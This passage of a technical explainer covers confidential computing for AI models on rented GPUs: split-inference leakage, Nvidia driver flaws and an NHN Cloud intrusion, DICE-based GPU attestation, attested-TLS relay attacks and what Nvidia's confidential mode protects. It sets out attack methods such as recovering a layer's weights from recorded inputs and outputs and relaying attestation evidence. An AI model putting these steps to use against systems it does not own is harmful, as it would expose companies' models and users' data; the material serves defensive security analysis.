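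2. The GPU computes (4, 2) and stores the pair in shared memory, encrypted with the shared key.
3. The CPU reads the pair, computes (6, 10) and stores that in the same way.
4. The GPU reads the new pair and computes the answer, 6 + 5 = 11.

A probe on the memory would pick up only ciphertext. But because the resource manager made the key, it could decrypt the shared memory if it could reach the ciphertext, and it could impersonate either side during attestation. A safer design would let the CPU and GPU agree on a key directly, using identities built into the hardware, so that the manager never had access to it.

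Smith and colleagues suggest Intel's multi-key memory encryption for the shared memory. The encryption alone doesn't keep out the hypervisor, so the machine would also have to block the hypervisor's access to that memory.

The split has a deeper problem, which no choice of key can solve. The GPU sees the numbers that go into the confidential layer and the numbers that come out. Someone who controls the GPU can learn two things from them:

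- **The user's input.** Layer 1 is public, so an attacker can run it backwards. Two numbers with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2 must be 3 and 1.
- **The confidential weights.** The input (0.5, 0.5) makes layer 1 produce (1, 0), and layer 2 answers (2, 1). The input (0.5, −0.5) produces (0, 1), and layer 2 answers (−1, 3). Those four numbers are all of layer 2's weights.

An attacker who records the inputs and outputs of a linear layer with n inputs can calculate its weights from n sufficiently different examples. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 4,096 examples are enough to recover all 16.8 million weights. Each token in a prompt supplies one example, so five prompts of 1,000 tokens might be enough. Rounding and activation functions make the calculation harder, and hiding several layers together makes it much harder. But an attacker can also train a substitute on the recorded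 inputs and outputs without recovering the exact weights.

Experiments on real networks support both concerns. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) reconstructed images from the values that one part of a split network passed to the other. The reconstructions got worse as the data went through more layers before the split. Extra layers may not protect text in the same way, because *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that recovers the exact prompt from a language model's internal values.

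For weights, the most direct test is *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024), by Ziqi Zhang, Chen Gong and colleagues. They examined existing schemes that put the sensitive part of a network in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and leave the rest on an exposed GPU. Attackers who combined the exposed layers with public models and data could often build a good copy of the model, and could also infer whether particular examples were in the training data. The best place to split the network varied between models and datasets, so a company couldn't choose it by a simple rule.

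These schemes divide the network after training has already spread private information throughout it. Zhang, Gong and colleagues instead divide the model before training. Their design, TEESlice, starts with a public model on the GPU and trains small private additions that run in the TEE, so the exposed weights contain nothing secret. In their tests, TEESlice protected the private part as effectively as running the entire model in the TEE, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier splitting schemes. It suits a company that adapts a public model, but not one whose whole model is secret.

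*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) hides the user's data by masking it. Suppose the GPU has to apply layer 1 to (3, 1). The CPU adds random numbers, say (5, 2), and sends (8, 3). The GPU returns (11, 5). The CPU has already computed that layer 1 turns (5, 2) into (7, 3), so it subtracts (7, 3) and gets the result, (4, 2). If the random numbers are fresh each time and the arithmetic is suitable, the masked values reveal nothing about the input. Slalom ran 4 to 11 times as fast as a TEE working alone, but it exposes the weights of every layer the GPU computes. To protect both the data and the weights, an AI company would need to combine masking with something like TEESlice.

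### When attackers reach the shared software

All of these ways to share a GPU depend on drivers and management software, which have had serious flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes CVE-2025-33220, a flaw in the software that divides Nvidia GPUs among virtual machines. It could have let a malicious virtual machine escape and take over the hypervisor. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23285* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, describes a less severe flaw in the same software that could cause denial of service, and records no exploitation.

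Containers carry a similar risk. A container is a packaged program with its own files, but it shares the operating system's core, and usually the GPU driver, with other containers on the machine. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) reported a flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, that could let an attacker break out of a container.

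In late 2026, attackers used flaws of this general kind against NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider. According to a company notice of 6 December, reported in Lee Jun-young's *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹* (2026), the attackers exploited a flaw in Nvidia's GPU driver to enter a container at the company's AI data centre in Gwangju. The first attempt came on 29 November. EastMoney's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口* (2026) adds that they then reached the hypervisor. NHN Cloud found signs that some customers' virtual machines on that hypervisor had communicated with outside systems.

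NHN Cloud has not disclosed which flaws the attackers used. Nvidia had published five high-severity flaws in its display driver on 30 September, but according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attackers used any of them.

The extent of the damage is also unclear. The company said in its notice that it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. Three days later, Han Su-min (2026) reported in *GPU 뚫리면 고객사 서버까지…AI데이터센터 해킹 통로 곳곳에* a leak of data on about 6.06 million members of NHN Payco, a payment service that uses NHN Cloud. Han links the leak to the intrusion but does not explain how the data got out.

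NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machine they had passed through and notified the affected customers. It also disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool, as ThreatRoundup reported. The compromised tool matters for the Intel design because, if the resource manager runs as ordinary software on the host, an intruder who controls the hypervisor can probably take its keys and gain access to the memory that the CPU and GPU share. The application allows the manager to be either software or hardware, but only a manager that the hypervisor can't reach would be safe here.

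MIG alone would probably not have stopped this intrusion, because dividing the engines does not fix the driver that controls them. Confidential virtual machines would have made it harder for the attackers to read customers' memory from the hypervisor. Prompt updates also help once a fix exists. In May 2026, a consortium that pools computers for research warned its members about an earlier set of Nvidia driver flaws and identified the Linux flaws as the most relevant to shared GPUs (OSG, 2026).

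Hong Jun-ho, a security professor at Sungshin Women's University, told Han that providers should also monitor the GPUs themselves for abnormal use, unauthorised computation, changes to administrators' rights and outbound data transfers. Smith and colleagues describe a hardware integrity verification engine that could do some of this. It tracks the GPU's state, power use and bandwidth independently of customers' jobs. It would probably detect stolen computing time more easily than stolen prompts, because prompts are small.

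## How can a customer check the processor before sending a model?

A company sending its model to a rented machine cannot see the hardware. An intruder who controls the hypervisor, as in the NHN Cloud attack, could offer a machine with altered firmware or with the GPU's encryption switched off, and software on that machine could still report that everything was normal. With attestation, the company relies instead on evidence signed by the chip. This helps only if altered firmware can't produce the same signature, which depends largely on where the signing keys come from.

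### Keys that depend on the code

Zage and colleagues derive the GPU's keys in layers, following the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. The bottom layer is the root of trust, which holds a device secret, a random number that differs from chip to chip. In one version, a tamper-resistant fuse stores the secret and erases it if someone tries to probe the fuse. The GPU can then no longer sign evidence properly, which alerts customers.

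When the GPU starts, each layer measures the next one. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the code. A one-way function combines the measurement with the current layer's secret to produce a key seed for the next layer:

- s₁ = F(U, H(firmware))
- s₂ = F(s₁, H(resource manager))
- s₃ = F(s₂, H(engine software))

U is the unique device secret, H is the hash and F is the one-way function. F is easy to compute, but nobody can work backwards from its output, so the engine software can't use s₃ to find s₂ or U.

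A toy version is simple enough to work out by hand. Let F square the first number, add the second and keep the last three digits. (A real F uses far larger numbers, and this one would be easy to reverse.) Suppose U is 417 and the firmware's measurement is 52. Then 417² + 52 = 173,941, so s₁ is 941. The next two seeds follow in the same way. The right-hand columns show what happens if someone changes one firmware file and the firmware's measurement becomes 690:

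| Layer | Original measurement | Original seed | New measurement | New seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 52 | 941 | 690 | 579 |
| Resource manager | 318 | 799 | 318 | 559 |
| Engine software | 76 | 477 | 76 | 557 |

The resource manager and engine software are the same as before, but their seeds have changed too. If only the engine software had changed, the first two seeds would have stayed the same.

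Each layer uses its seed to generate an identity key and signs a certificate containing the next layer's measurement. The root of trust certifies the firmware, the firmware certifies the resource manager, and so on. A manager on the GPU collects the certificates and gives them to the customer.

The root of trust measures the firmware before any later layer starts, so if the firmware had been altered, the chain of certificates would begin with an unfamiliar measurement. Altered firmware could misreport the layers that follow it, but it can't hide its own alteration by signing with the original key, because it never receives the seed 941.

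A GPU has many engines running the same software, so Zage and colleagues mix a different value, such as the engine's position, into each engine's seed. If the evidence shows that someone has tampered with one engine, the customer can avoid it and use the others. The compromised engine can't impersonate them because it doesn't have their keys.

To interpret a measurement, the customer needs a list of approved values, usually from the maker. A match shows only that the code is the approved version, which may still have bugs. If attackers exploit such a bug while the GPU is running, the start-up measurements don't change, so the GPU would still pass the check.

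### Delivering the model

Once the GPU has keys of its own, the customer can encrypt a model so that only that GPU can read it. An exchange based on the design by Zage and colleagues, with a nonce (a random number used only once) to rule out old evidence, would look like this:

1. The customer sends a nonce and asks for evidence.
2. The GPU engine returns its certificates, a signature over the nonce, and a public key that Zage and colleagues call a key-encryption key.
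3. The customer checks the signatures, the measurements and the nonce. If any of them is wrong, it stops.
4. The customer generates a random content key and encrypts the weights with it. It then encrypts, or "wraps", the content key with the key-encryption key.
5. The engine unwraps the content key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the GPU.

The customer uses two keys because public-key encryption is much too slow for 140 gigabytes of weights. The content key is 32 bytes, or 384 bytes after wrapping with a 3,072-bit RSA key. To send the model to 100 GPUs, the customer can encrypt the weights once and wrap the content key separately for each one. The customer can also store the encrypted weights with the cloud provider in advance and send only the wrapped keys when it needs the machines.

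The signed evidence has to include the key-encryption key, so that someone who controls the host can't substitute a key of their own.

Zage and colleagues also let the engine demand attestation from the customer before it accepts any work, which could help protect other tenants.

### Updating the firmware

Because the keys depend on the code, a legitimate firmware update has the same effect as tampering: every later key changes. If the provider installs an update every month, customers could lose their sessions every month. Smith and colleagues describe a way to carry a session across the update. Suppose a customer is using an engine whose update counter stands at 6:

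1. An update manager on the GPU reads the engine's current state from a log.
2. It prepares the session, attestation and identity keys that the engine will use after the update. It can do this in advance because it already has the new firmware and can measure it.
3. The engine saves its working data, raises the counter to 7 and installs the update, in some cases without restarting.
4. The manager uses the existing session to move the customer to the new keys. It may run attestation again at this point.
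5. The engine records its new state in the log.

The counter can be stored in the root of trust, and the evidence can include its value. A customer who checked the engine when the counter was at 6 and later sees 7 knows that the earlier check is out of date, but not whether the change was good. It is safer to raise the counter before the installation, because a power failure between the two steps then leads to an unnecessary check instead of a missed change.

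Preparing keys in advance is safe only if the component preparing them is trustworthy. In the layered design, anyone who knows s₁ can calculate s₂ for any version of the resource manager. An attacker inside the update manager could therefore learn the new keys of every engine it manages. If the update fixes a flaw in the update manager itself, a deeper layer has to derive the new keys.

An attacker who had already stolen the old session's key through the flaw that the update repairs might be able to gain access to the new session as well. The customer should therefore insist on the optional second attestation, with newly agreed keys, before sending anything else.

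### Checking the CPU and GPU together

Customers can already buy a simpler form of this check. With Nvidia's GPUs, the confidential virtual machine on the CPU sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU and decides what to send over it. Evidence from the GPU alone is therefore not enough, as Intel (2026) points out in the documentation for its Trust Authority, an online service that checks both processors:

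1. Software in the virtual machine collects separate evidence from the CPU and the GPU and sends both to Intel.
2. Intel checks the CPU evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
3. Nvidia compares the GPU's measurements with its list of approved values and returns a signed token with the result.
4. Intel checks Nvidia's token, places it inside a token of its own and returns that to the customer's software.

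One request can cover up to eight GPUs. Intel and its customers have validated the service with Nvidia's H100 and B200.

The customer now depends on two companies' services as well as their chips. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and a model may fail to start. Intel offers a program that checks GPU evidence locally instead, but it still gets the approved values and certificate status from Nvidia.

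A token only records the result of a check, so something else has to release the key that decrypts the model. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) compares two ways to release the key for an encrypted disk. In one, an outside key broker holds the key and sends it to the virtual machine only after checking the machine's evidence. The customer can withdraw access by having the broker withhold the key, but a network failure can also lock out a legitimate machine. In the other, the virtual machine generates the key itself and seals it, so only the same machine in the same approved state can recover it. This works without a network connection, but nobody outside can revoke the key.

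For model weights, the broker seems the better choice because it lets the company withdraw permission later, although it can't take back a key it has already released.

### A test on Google Cloud

The security company CENSUS tested both checks in early 2025 on preview machines from Google Cloud with H100 GPUs and Intel TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. The separate CPU and GPU checks worked, but Intel's combined check did not work there because of compatibility problems. This may have changed, since Intel listed support for some cloud providers by June 2026.

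The engineers linked the two checks themselves. Their server created a certificate and put its hash in the CPU evidence, along with the client's nonce. After checking the CPU evidence, the client connected to the server, confirmed the server presented the same certificate, and asked for the GPU evidence. The client then uploaded its workload through the same server.

CENSUS found that the GPU evidence covers the firmware that Nvidia's driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange between the virtual machine and the GPU, so the customer has to check the driver through the CPU evidence, for example by measuring the whole disk image that contains it. The token in Intel's documentation lists a driver version, but this does not prove that the driver is genuine.

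The engineers also tried to reproduce the measurements independently:

| Component | Could CENSUS check it? |
|---|---|
| Parts of the virtual machine's start-up software | Yes, they predicted one of the main measurements exactly |
| Intel's program that signs the CPU evidence | Yes, they rebuilt it from source code and got the same measurement |
| Google's virtual firmware | Only partly, because Google published a signed copy but no source code |
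| Intel's TDX module, which isolates virtual machines | No, because Intel offered no way to reproduce it |

For the last two components, a correct measurement mainly tells the customer that Google or Intel approves of the code.

According to CENSUS, Intel's certification service can derive the private key that vouches for each processor's signing key. Intel could therefore sign false CPU evidence that would pass the usual signature checks, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. A customer of the Trust Authority also has to compare the returned token with the original evidence. Otherwise, the customer is trusting Intel's website instead of the hardware. During the tests, CENSUS found a bug that illustrated this risk and reported it to Intel.

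The engineers also found that a newer Nvidia driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed the virtual machine, and that they could not divide the GPU with MIG. They did not find out whether the cause was Google's configuration, the hardware or the software.

### Genuine evidence from another machine

Even if every measurement is correct, the evidence may come from a different machine than the one the customer is connected to. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a study of this problem in attested TLS, which adds this kind of evidence to a TLS connection.

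A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined systems that send the evidence during this handshake. An attacker between the customer and a genuine server can proceed as follows:

1. The customer opens a connection and sends a nonce, but reaches the attacker's machine.
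2. The attacker opens a second connection to a genuine server and passes on the nonce.
3. The genuine server signs evidence that includes the nonce.
4. The attacker forwards the evidence to the customer.
5. The customer finds nothing wrong with it and sends the key to its model, encrypted for the attacker.

The attacker hasn't forged anything. (Some hardware attacks do allow forgery, but this one doesn't need it.) To prevent the attack, the server has to put something in the evidence that ties it to one connection. Sardar and colleagues tested four such values:

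- the nonce that the customer sends as part of TLS
- a separate nonce for attestation
- the early exporter, which both sides calculate from the customer's opening message
- the server's public key

They also tested three combinations: the attestation nonce with the early exporter, with the public key, and with both. They modelled all seven options in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, and found that none prevented relaying.

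They tested the requirement that if a customer accepts evidence on a connection with secret x, and a genuine server produced that evidence on a connection with secret y, then x must equal y. The attack above violates this requirement because the customer shares x with the attacker, and the attacker shares a different secret, y, with the server.

Sardar and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection, depending on which secret x and y stand for. At level 1, x and y stand for the first secret the two sides agree on. At level 2, they stand for the key that protects the client's last handshake message, and at level 3, for the key that protects the data the client sends afterwards, such as a model. Evidence sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at most, because the level 3 key also depends on messages the server sends later.

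### How serious is the flaw?

The attack is easy if the evidence contains only a nonce, because the attacker can pass the nonce along. If the evidence also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. An attacker would also need the private key for CENSUS's test server, because that server tied its evidence to a certificate.

People disagree about how hard it is to get that private key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, a summary of the public vulnerability record, states that an attacker needs physical access or an advanced attack on the processor. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, say physical access isn't necessary. The private key usually belongs to ordinary software inside the virtual machine, so a bug could leak it, or the operator could give a copy to another component. The key might also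 be predictable. They point to a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success, but do not claim that it exposed any particular attested connection.

Sardar and colleagues have the stronger case, at least for design purposes. Customers use attestation so they don't have to rely on every piece of software being free of bugs, and a single leaked key shouldn't let another machine present the evidence as its own.

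CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI, as affected on Intel and AMD processors. Sardar and colleagues also named Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service as affected. In July 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its own vulnerable software, and engineers who had proposed one version as an internet standard withdrew their draft. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable.

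An earlier study, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), described a related problem called diversion attacks, in which an attacker steers the customer to a different machine from the one it meant to reach. These attacks affected both Intel's RA-TLS, which produces the evidence before the handshake, and a design that sends it during the handshake.

### Proposed repairs

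Sardar and colleagues recommend attestation after the handshake. Both sides then calculate a new exporter value from the connection's secrets, and the server includes it in its evidence. In a relay, the two connections have different secrets, so the value in the evidence doesn't match the one the customer calculated. The customer must wait for this check before sending anything confidential. The server can repeat the check during a long session, for instance after a firmware update. Privasys, another affected company, moved to this method in September 2026.

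Designers can also improve the evidence inside the handshake. Sardar (2025) compared five changes to TLS and found that one reached level 2 and none reached level 3. Cocos AI has since redesigned its system, and Oina and Miladinovic write in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that it now reaches level 2 and fixes the original flaw. But in August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed two more flaws, both rated critical, in the software that implements its attested TLS. One could make the software accept evidence from an AMD processor even if the field that ties that evidence to a connection was empty.

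Other researchers have proposed ways to keep existing TLS software or detect a relay by different means:

- **Using the server's one-time value.** In each handshake, the server generates a secret number y and sends a public value Y = gʸ. TLSLatch, the system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), puts a hash of Y in the evidence. An attacker who sends a different Y fails the check, and one who forwards the genuine Y can't calculate the connection's keys without y. The method needs no changes to the TLS software, but it relies on the virtual machine to keep y secret. Sardar and colleagues have criticised another proposal for leaving out any shared secret, and the same objection may apply here.
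- **Using a key from the machine.** In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs on the same machine derive the same key. One encrypts the customer's nonce and the other decrypts it. If an attacker has relayed the request to another machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.
- **Checking who owns the machine.** *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes evidence that a machine belongs to a particular organisation, one that the customer trusts to prevent physical attacks. It treats a server certificate in the evidence as a robust defence against relaying, which Sardar and colleagues dispute because the certificate's private key may leak without physical access.
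- **Protecting the private key.** *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, published on Google Cloud's community site, accepts the relay finding and recommends SVSM, a small trusted layer inside the virtual machine that can hold the key separately from ordinary software.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Steve Van Lare (2026) of Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the hardware is sound and the protocol is at fault. Van Lare suggests checking the machine first, then giving it a secret that it must use to open the connection. An attacker's machine would not have the secret, so it could not open the connection. But Van Lare doesn't explain how the secret reaches the right machine. If the customer sent it over a relayed connection, the attacker would receive it too.

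The wrapped keys in the Intel design could solve this delivery problem. If the signed evidence includes the public half of the GPU's key-encryption key, an attacker who relays the evidence gets only a wrapped content key that they can't open. This protects the weights as long as the private half never leaves the GPU. The private half is probably safer in a GPU engine that runs little besides its own firmware than in a virtual machine full of ordinary software.

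## What do the AI processors on sale actually protect?

Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts weights and prompts on their way to and from the GPU. On the H100, it leaves them in plaintext in the GPU's own memory, where a hardware firewall keeps the host out. Newer products differ mainly in whether they also encrypt the links between GPUs and the traffic to memory chips outside the GPU's package.

Nvidia introduced the mode in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and has since extended it to Blackwell (B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000) and Rubin. On Hopper and Blackwell, it normally works with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which uses Intel TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

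### Starting in confidential mode

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how the mode works. Most of the detail comes from Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who reconstructed it on an H100. Start-up goes roughly like this, although the exact order of some steps isn't public:

1. An administrator switches the mode on. The GPU stores the setting and applies it at the next reset.
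2. The GPU's boot processor checks that Nvidia signed its firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip checks it too.
3. The driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, supplies firmware for the GPU's management processor. The GPU checks those signatures before running the code.
4. A security processor called SEC2 sets aside most of the GPU's memory as the compute protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from it.
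5. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it.
6. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation evidence and then allows programs to run.

The administrator in step 1 may be the attacker. They could leave the mode off, or choose a developer version that encrypts traffic but allows access to the GPU's performance counters. An attacker might use those counters to infer what a program is doing. The customer has to rely on step 6 to catch either choice. According to Nvidia (2025), attestation fails for a GPU in developer mode.

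The copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU, use 32 of the 44 keys. Each of the eight engines has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel. The other 12 keys protect messages to and from the management processor and commands to SEC2. If one key leaks, an attacker can therefore read only part of the traffic, but an attacker who learns the master secret can derive all the keys.

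The firewall closes a route that administrators normally use. On an ordinary GPU, the host can reach control registers and memory through address ranges on the PCI Express (PCIe) bus. Gu and colleagues tested one such range by reading all 16 megabytes of it, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error code. In confidential mode, 0.02 per cent did, leaving 1,042 readable locations. Nvidia hasn't published what most of these contain, and Gu and colleagues want the company to explain why the host still needs them.

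Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians work on a machine remotely. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU restricts this controller to basic health information. The GPU also disables the hardware debugging port and, outside developer mode, the performance counters.

### One block of weights on its way to the GPU

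The GPU can't read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, so the driver passes data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both sides can reach. Suppose the company is loading 4,096 bytes of its model, or 2,048 weights:

1. The serving software holds the block in the virtual machine's private memory. The CPU encrypts that memory, but software inside the virtual machine sees plaintext.
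2. The driver encrypts the block with AES-GCM, using one of the copy-engine keys and the next initialization vector (IV). This also produces a MAC.
3. The driver puts the ciphertext and MAC in the bounce buffer.
4. A copy engine fetches them over the PCIe bus.
5. The copy engine checks the MAC, decrypts the block and writes the plaintext into the protected region.
6. The GPU's compute engines read the weights from there.

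The hypervisor can read the bounce buffer, but the buffer holds only ciphertext. Any change to the ciphertext makes the MAC check fail, and the copy engine keeps its own count of IVs to detect replays.

The GPU also restricts what a program can do with the weights. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, any access to memory outside it causes a fault. A malicious GPU kernel therefore can't write the weights directly to the host's memory. It would have to use a copy engine, which encrypts data as it leaves, and the host doesn't have the key. This restriction is a general form of the output rule that the Intel filings lack, but it doesn't stop software inside the virtual machine from decrypting the weights and sending them elsewhere.

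### What each product encrypts

| Product | GPU memory | Link to the CPU | Links between GPUs | Who gets the GPUs | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, single | plaintext behind a firewall | encrypted, bounce buffer | not used | one GPU per virtual machine | no direct transfers from network cards |
| H100, group of eight | plaintext behind a firewall | encrypted, bounce buffer | plaintext | all eight GPUs to one virtual machine | no key rotation, no direct transfers from network cards |
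| B200 and B300 | probably plaintext behind a firewall | encrypted, bounce buffer | encrypted | up to eight GPUs to one virtual machine | no key rotation on the B200 in August 2025 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | encrypted | encrypted, bounce buffer | not used | one GPU per virtual machine | no key rotation in August 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | protected, method unclear | encrypted | encrypted | up to 72 GPUs in one protected group | limits not listed in Nvidia's overview |

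**H100.** The 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example doesn't fit on one 80-gigabyte H100. To use several in confidential mode, the company has to take a whole server with eight GPUs and four switches and run it in what Nvidia calls Protected PCIe mode. The GPUs then send data to each other over NVLink in plaintext, which Nvidia said at the mode's launch was done to improve performance. This traffic can reveal parts of a prompt, so the company has to trust that nobody has put a probe on those links.

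**B200 and B300.** These GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, but the software for it arrived later than the hardware. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but Nvidia's release notes from the same month still limited each virtual machine to one GPU. Both models now support groups of eight, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. A customer therefore needs to check the driver and firmware versions as well as the chip model. Even within a group, one GPU can't directly access another's protected region. Gu and colleagues expect the sending GPU to encrypt data into a small unprotected area of its memory, from which the receiving GPU copies and decrypts it.

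**RTX PRO 6000.** Unlike the H100, the RTX PRO 6000 uses separate memory chips on the circuit board, and it encrypts the traffic between the GPU and those chips. Nvidia's release notes mention this encryption but no check for altered or outdated data. If there is no such check, the GPU is open to the replay attacks that counters and integrity trees prevent.

Nvidia's **Vera Rubin NVL72** is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. It became generally available on Oracle's cloud on 27 October 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts all of its buses. Software could not do this at full speed, because each GPU can exchange 3.6 terabytes per second with others, according to Nvidia's technical overview. That is more than 2,700 times the speed that Yang and Jog measured for the H100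 driver's encryption software. On its product page, Nvidia states that the rack protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states", but doesn't specify whether it encrypts the memory or only blocks access to it. The tests by Gu and colleagues cover only the H100, so they can't confirm these claims.

Not every computer with a Blackwell GPU supports confidential computing. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirmed that the DGX Spark, a small computer with a Blackwell GPU, lacks it.

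### Missing features

Key rotation replaces the encryption keys while a virtual machine is running. It matters because an initialization vector (IV) must never repeat under the same key. The IV is 96 bits long, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Using all 2^96 values would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages per second. Yet Nvidia warns that applications in the eight-GPU H100 mode crash when they run out of IVs. They presumably run out because only part of each IV is used to count messages.

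A crash is safer than a repeated IV, but it interrupts the service. To get new keys in that mode, the customer has to shut down the virtual machine and start another, which means checking the GPUs again and reloading the weights.

Confidential mode also offers few ways to share GPUs. It assigns whole GPUs to a virtual machine. In August 2025, Nvidia didn't support the Multi-Process Service in this mode, and CENSUS couldn't divide its H100 with MIG. Several confidential virtual machines can run on one server if each has its own GPU. But in Nvidia's system for containers, all the GPUs on a server must go to a single virtual machine, according to Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*. A customer with a small model may therefore have to pay for hardware it can't fully use.

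Confidential mode also doesn't work with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU's memory. Companies use GPUDirect RDMA to train one model across many servers. Without it, that traffic has to take a longer route through the virtual machine.

### Renting the whole server

A company running a secret model on a provider's hardware may not want to depend on the provider's hypervisor. On 21 October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a customer rent a dedicated server and install its own software on it. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that Nvidia intends it for developers of frontier models who use other companies' data centres.

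The three forms that Nvidia now offers differ in whom the customer has to trust:

| Form | What the customer controls | Who is kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | the whole server's software | the owner of the hardware |
| Confidential virtual machine | one virtual machine | the hypervisor and other host software |
| Confidential container | one packaged program | the host software, if the customer's policy is enforced |

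Bare metal removes the provider's software from the trusted computing base but adds the customer's own. Nvidia states in its documentation that the customer's host software and administrators remain trusted. An intruder who took over the host, as in the NHN Cloud attack, could therefore do more damage on bare metal than to a confidential virtual machine. Bare metal suits an AI laboratory that trusts its own engineers more than the data centre's.

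### Letting the GPU read private memory directly

Bounce buffers require extra copying and software encryption, which costs time. They also leave it to programmers to work out which pieces of data need protection. A newer approach, often called trusted I/O, lets the GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory itself. It depends on several standards:

- **SPDM** lets the CPU and the GPU authenticate each other and agree on keys. Nvidia's current mode already uses it.
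- **IDE** (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic on the PCIe bus in hardware and detects changes to it.
- **TDISP** (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls how a device joins a confidential virtual machine and leaves it again.

Intel's version on the CPU side is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. With either one, loading the same block of weights would go like this:

1. A trusted component on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the virtual machine.
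2. The virtual machine accepts the GPU.
3. The GPU requests the block from private memory. A marker in the request, called the T-bit, identifies it as trusted traffic.
4. The host's address-translation hardware checks that the block belongs to the virtual machine that accepted this GPU.
5. The block crosses the bus under IDE encryption, and the GPU writes it into its protected region.

With direct access, the driver no longer encrypts anything, and there is no shared buffer for the hypervisor to examine. But the virtual machine has to trust the GPU with more. A faulty or compromised GPU that uses bounce buffers can read only what the driver puts in them, while one with direct access might be able to read the rest of the virtual machine's private memory, including the keys to other services.

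Every part of the path has to support the standards. Nertney and Mandakolathur say this includes the firmware, the drivers and any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU. They list the B100 and B200 as capable but describe direct access as a future option.

Progress since then has been slow. Gu and colleagues found in the notes for driver version 590 that Hopper and Blackwell still relied on bounce buffers. Linux gained its first support for PCIe encryption and device authentication with version 6.19 in February 2026, and more is planned for later releases. When Nvidia later measured the B300's performance with driver 595, the host ran Linux 6.17, so the test almost certainly used bounce buffers. In late 2026, a customer renting Hopper or Blackwell GPUs should expect bounce buffers unless the provider documents otherwise. In Vera Rubin, a version of NVLink also connects the CPUs to the GPUs,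 so the platform's protection may not depend on PCIe in the same way.

### Reconstructing an undocumented system

Nvidia's firmware and much of its driver software are closed, so customers can't easily check its claims. Gu and colleagues, who presented their work at the MLSys conference in 2026, inferred how the closed parts work from what they could observe. They first added code to the parts of the driver whose source code Nvidia has published, to record each message to the GPU. For the closed parts, they replaced a standard encryption library with a modified copy that logged every use. They then compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

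Their test machine had eight H100s and AMD processors, but they could assign only one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. They identified six paths by which data crosses the bus:

| Traffic | What Nvidia protects | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Management requests | contents encrypted | queue pointers and headers |
| Small transfers through the management processor | contents encrypted | timing that hints at their size |
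| Reports of memory faults | contents encrypted | a pointer that moves with each fault |
| Automatic movement of pages between CPU and GPU memory | data and most commands encrypted | queue pointers and completion signals in the set-up channel |
| Commands to wipe freed memory | commands signed | the commands themselves, and the signals that report completion |
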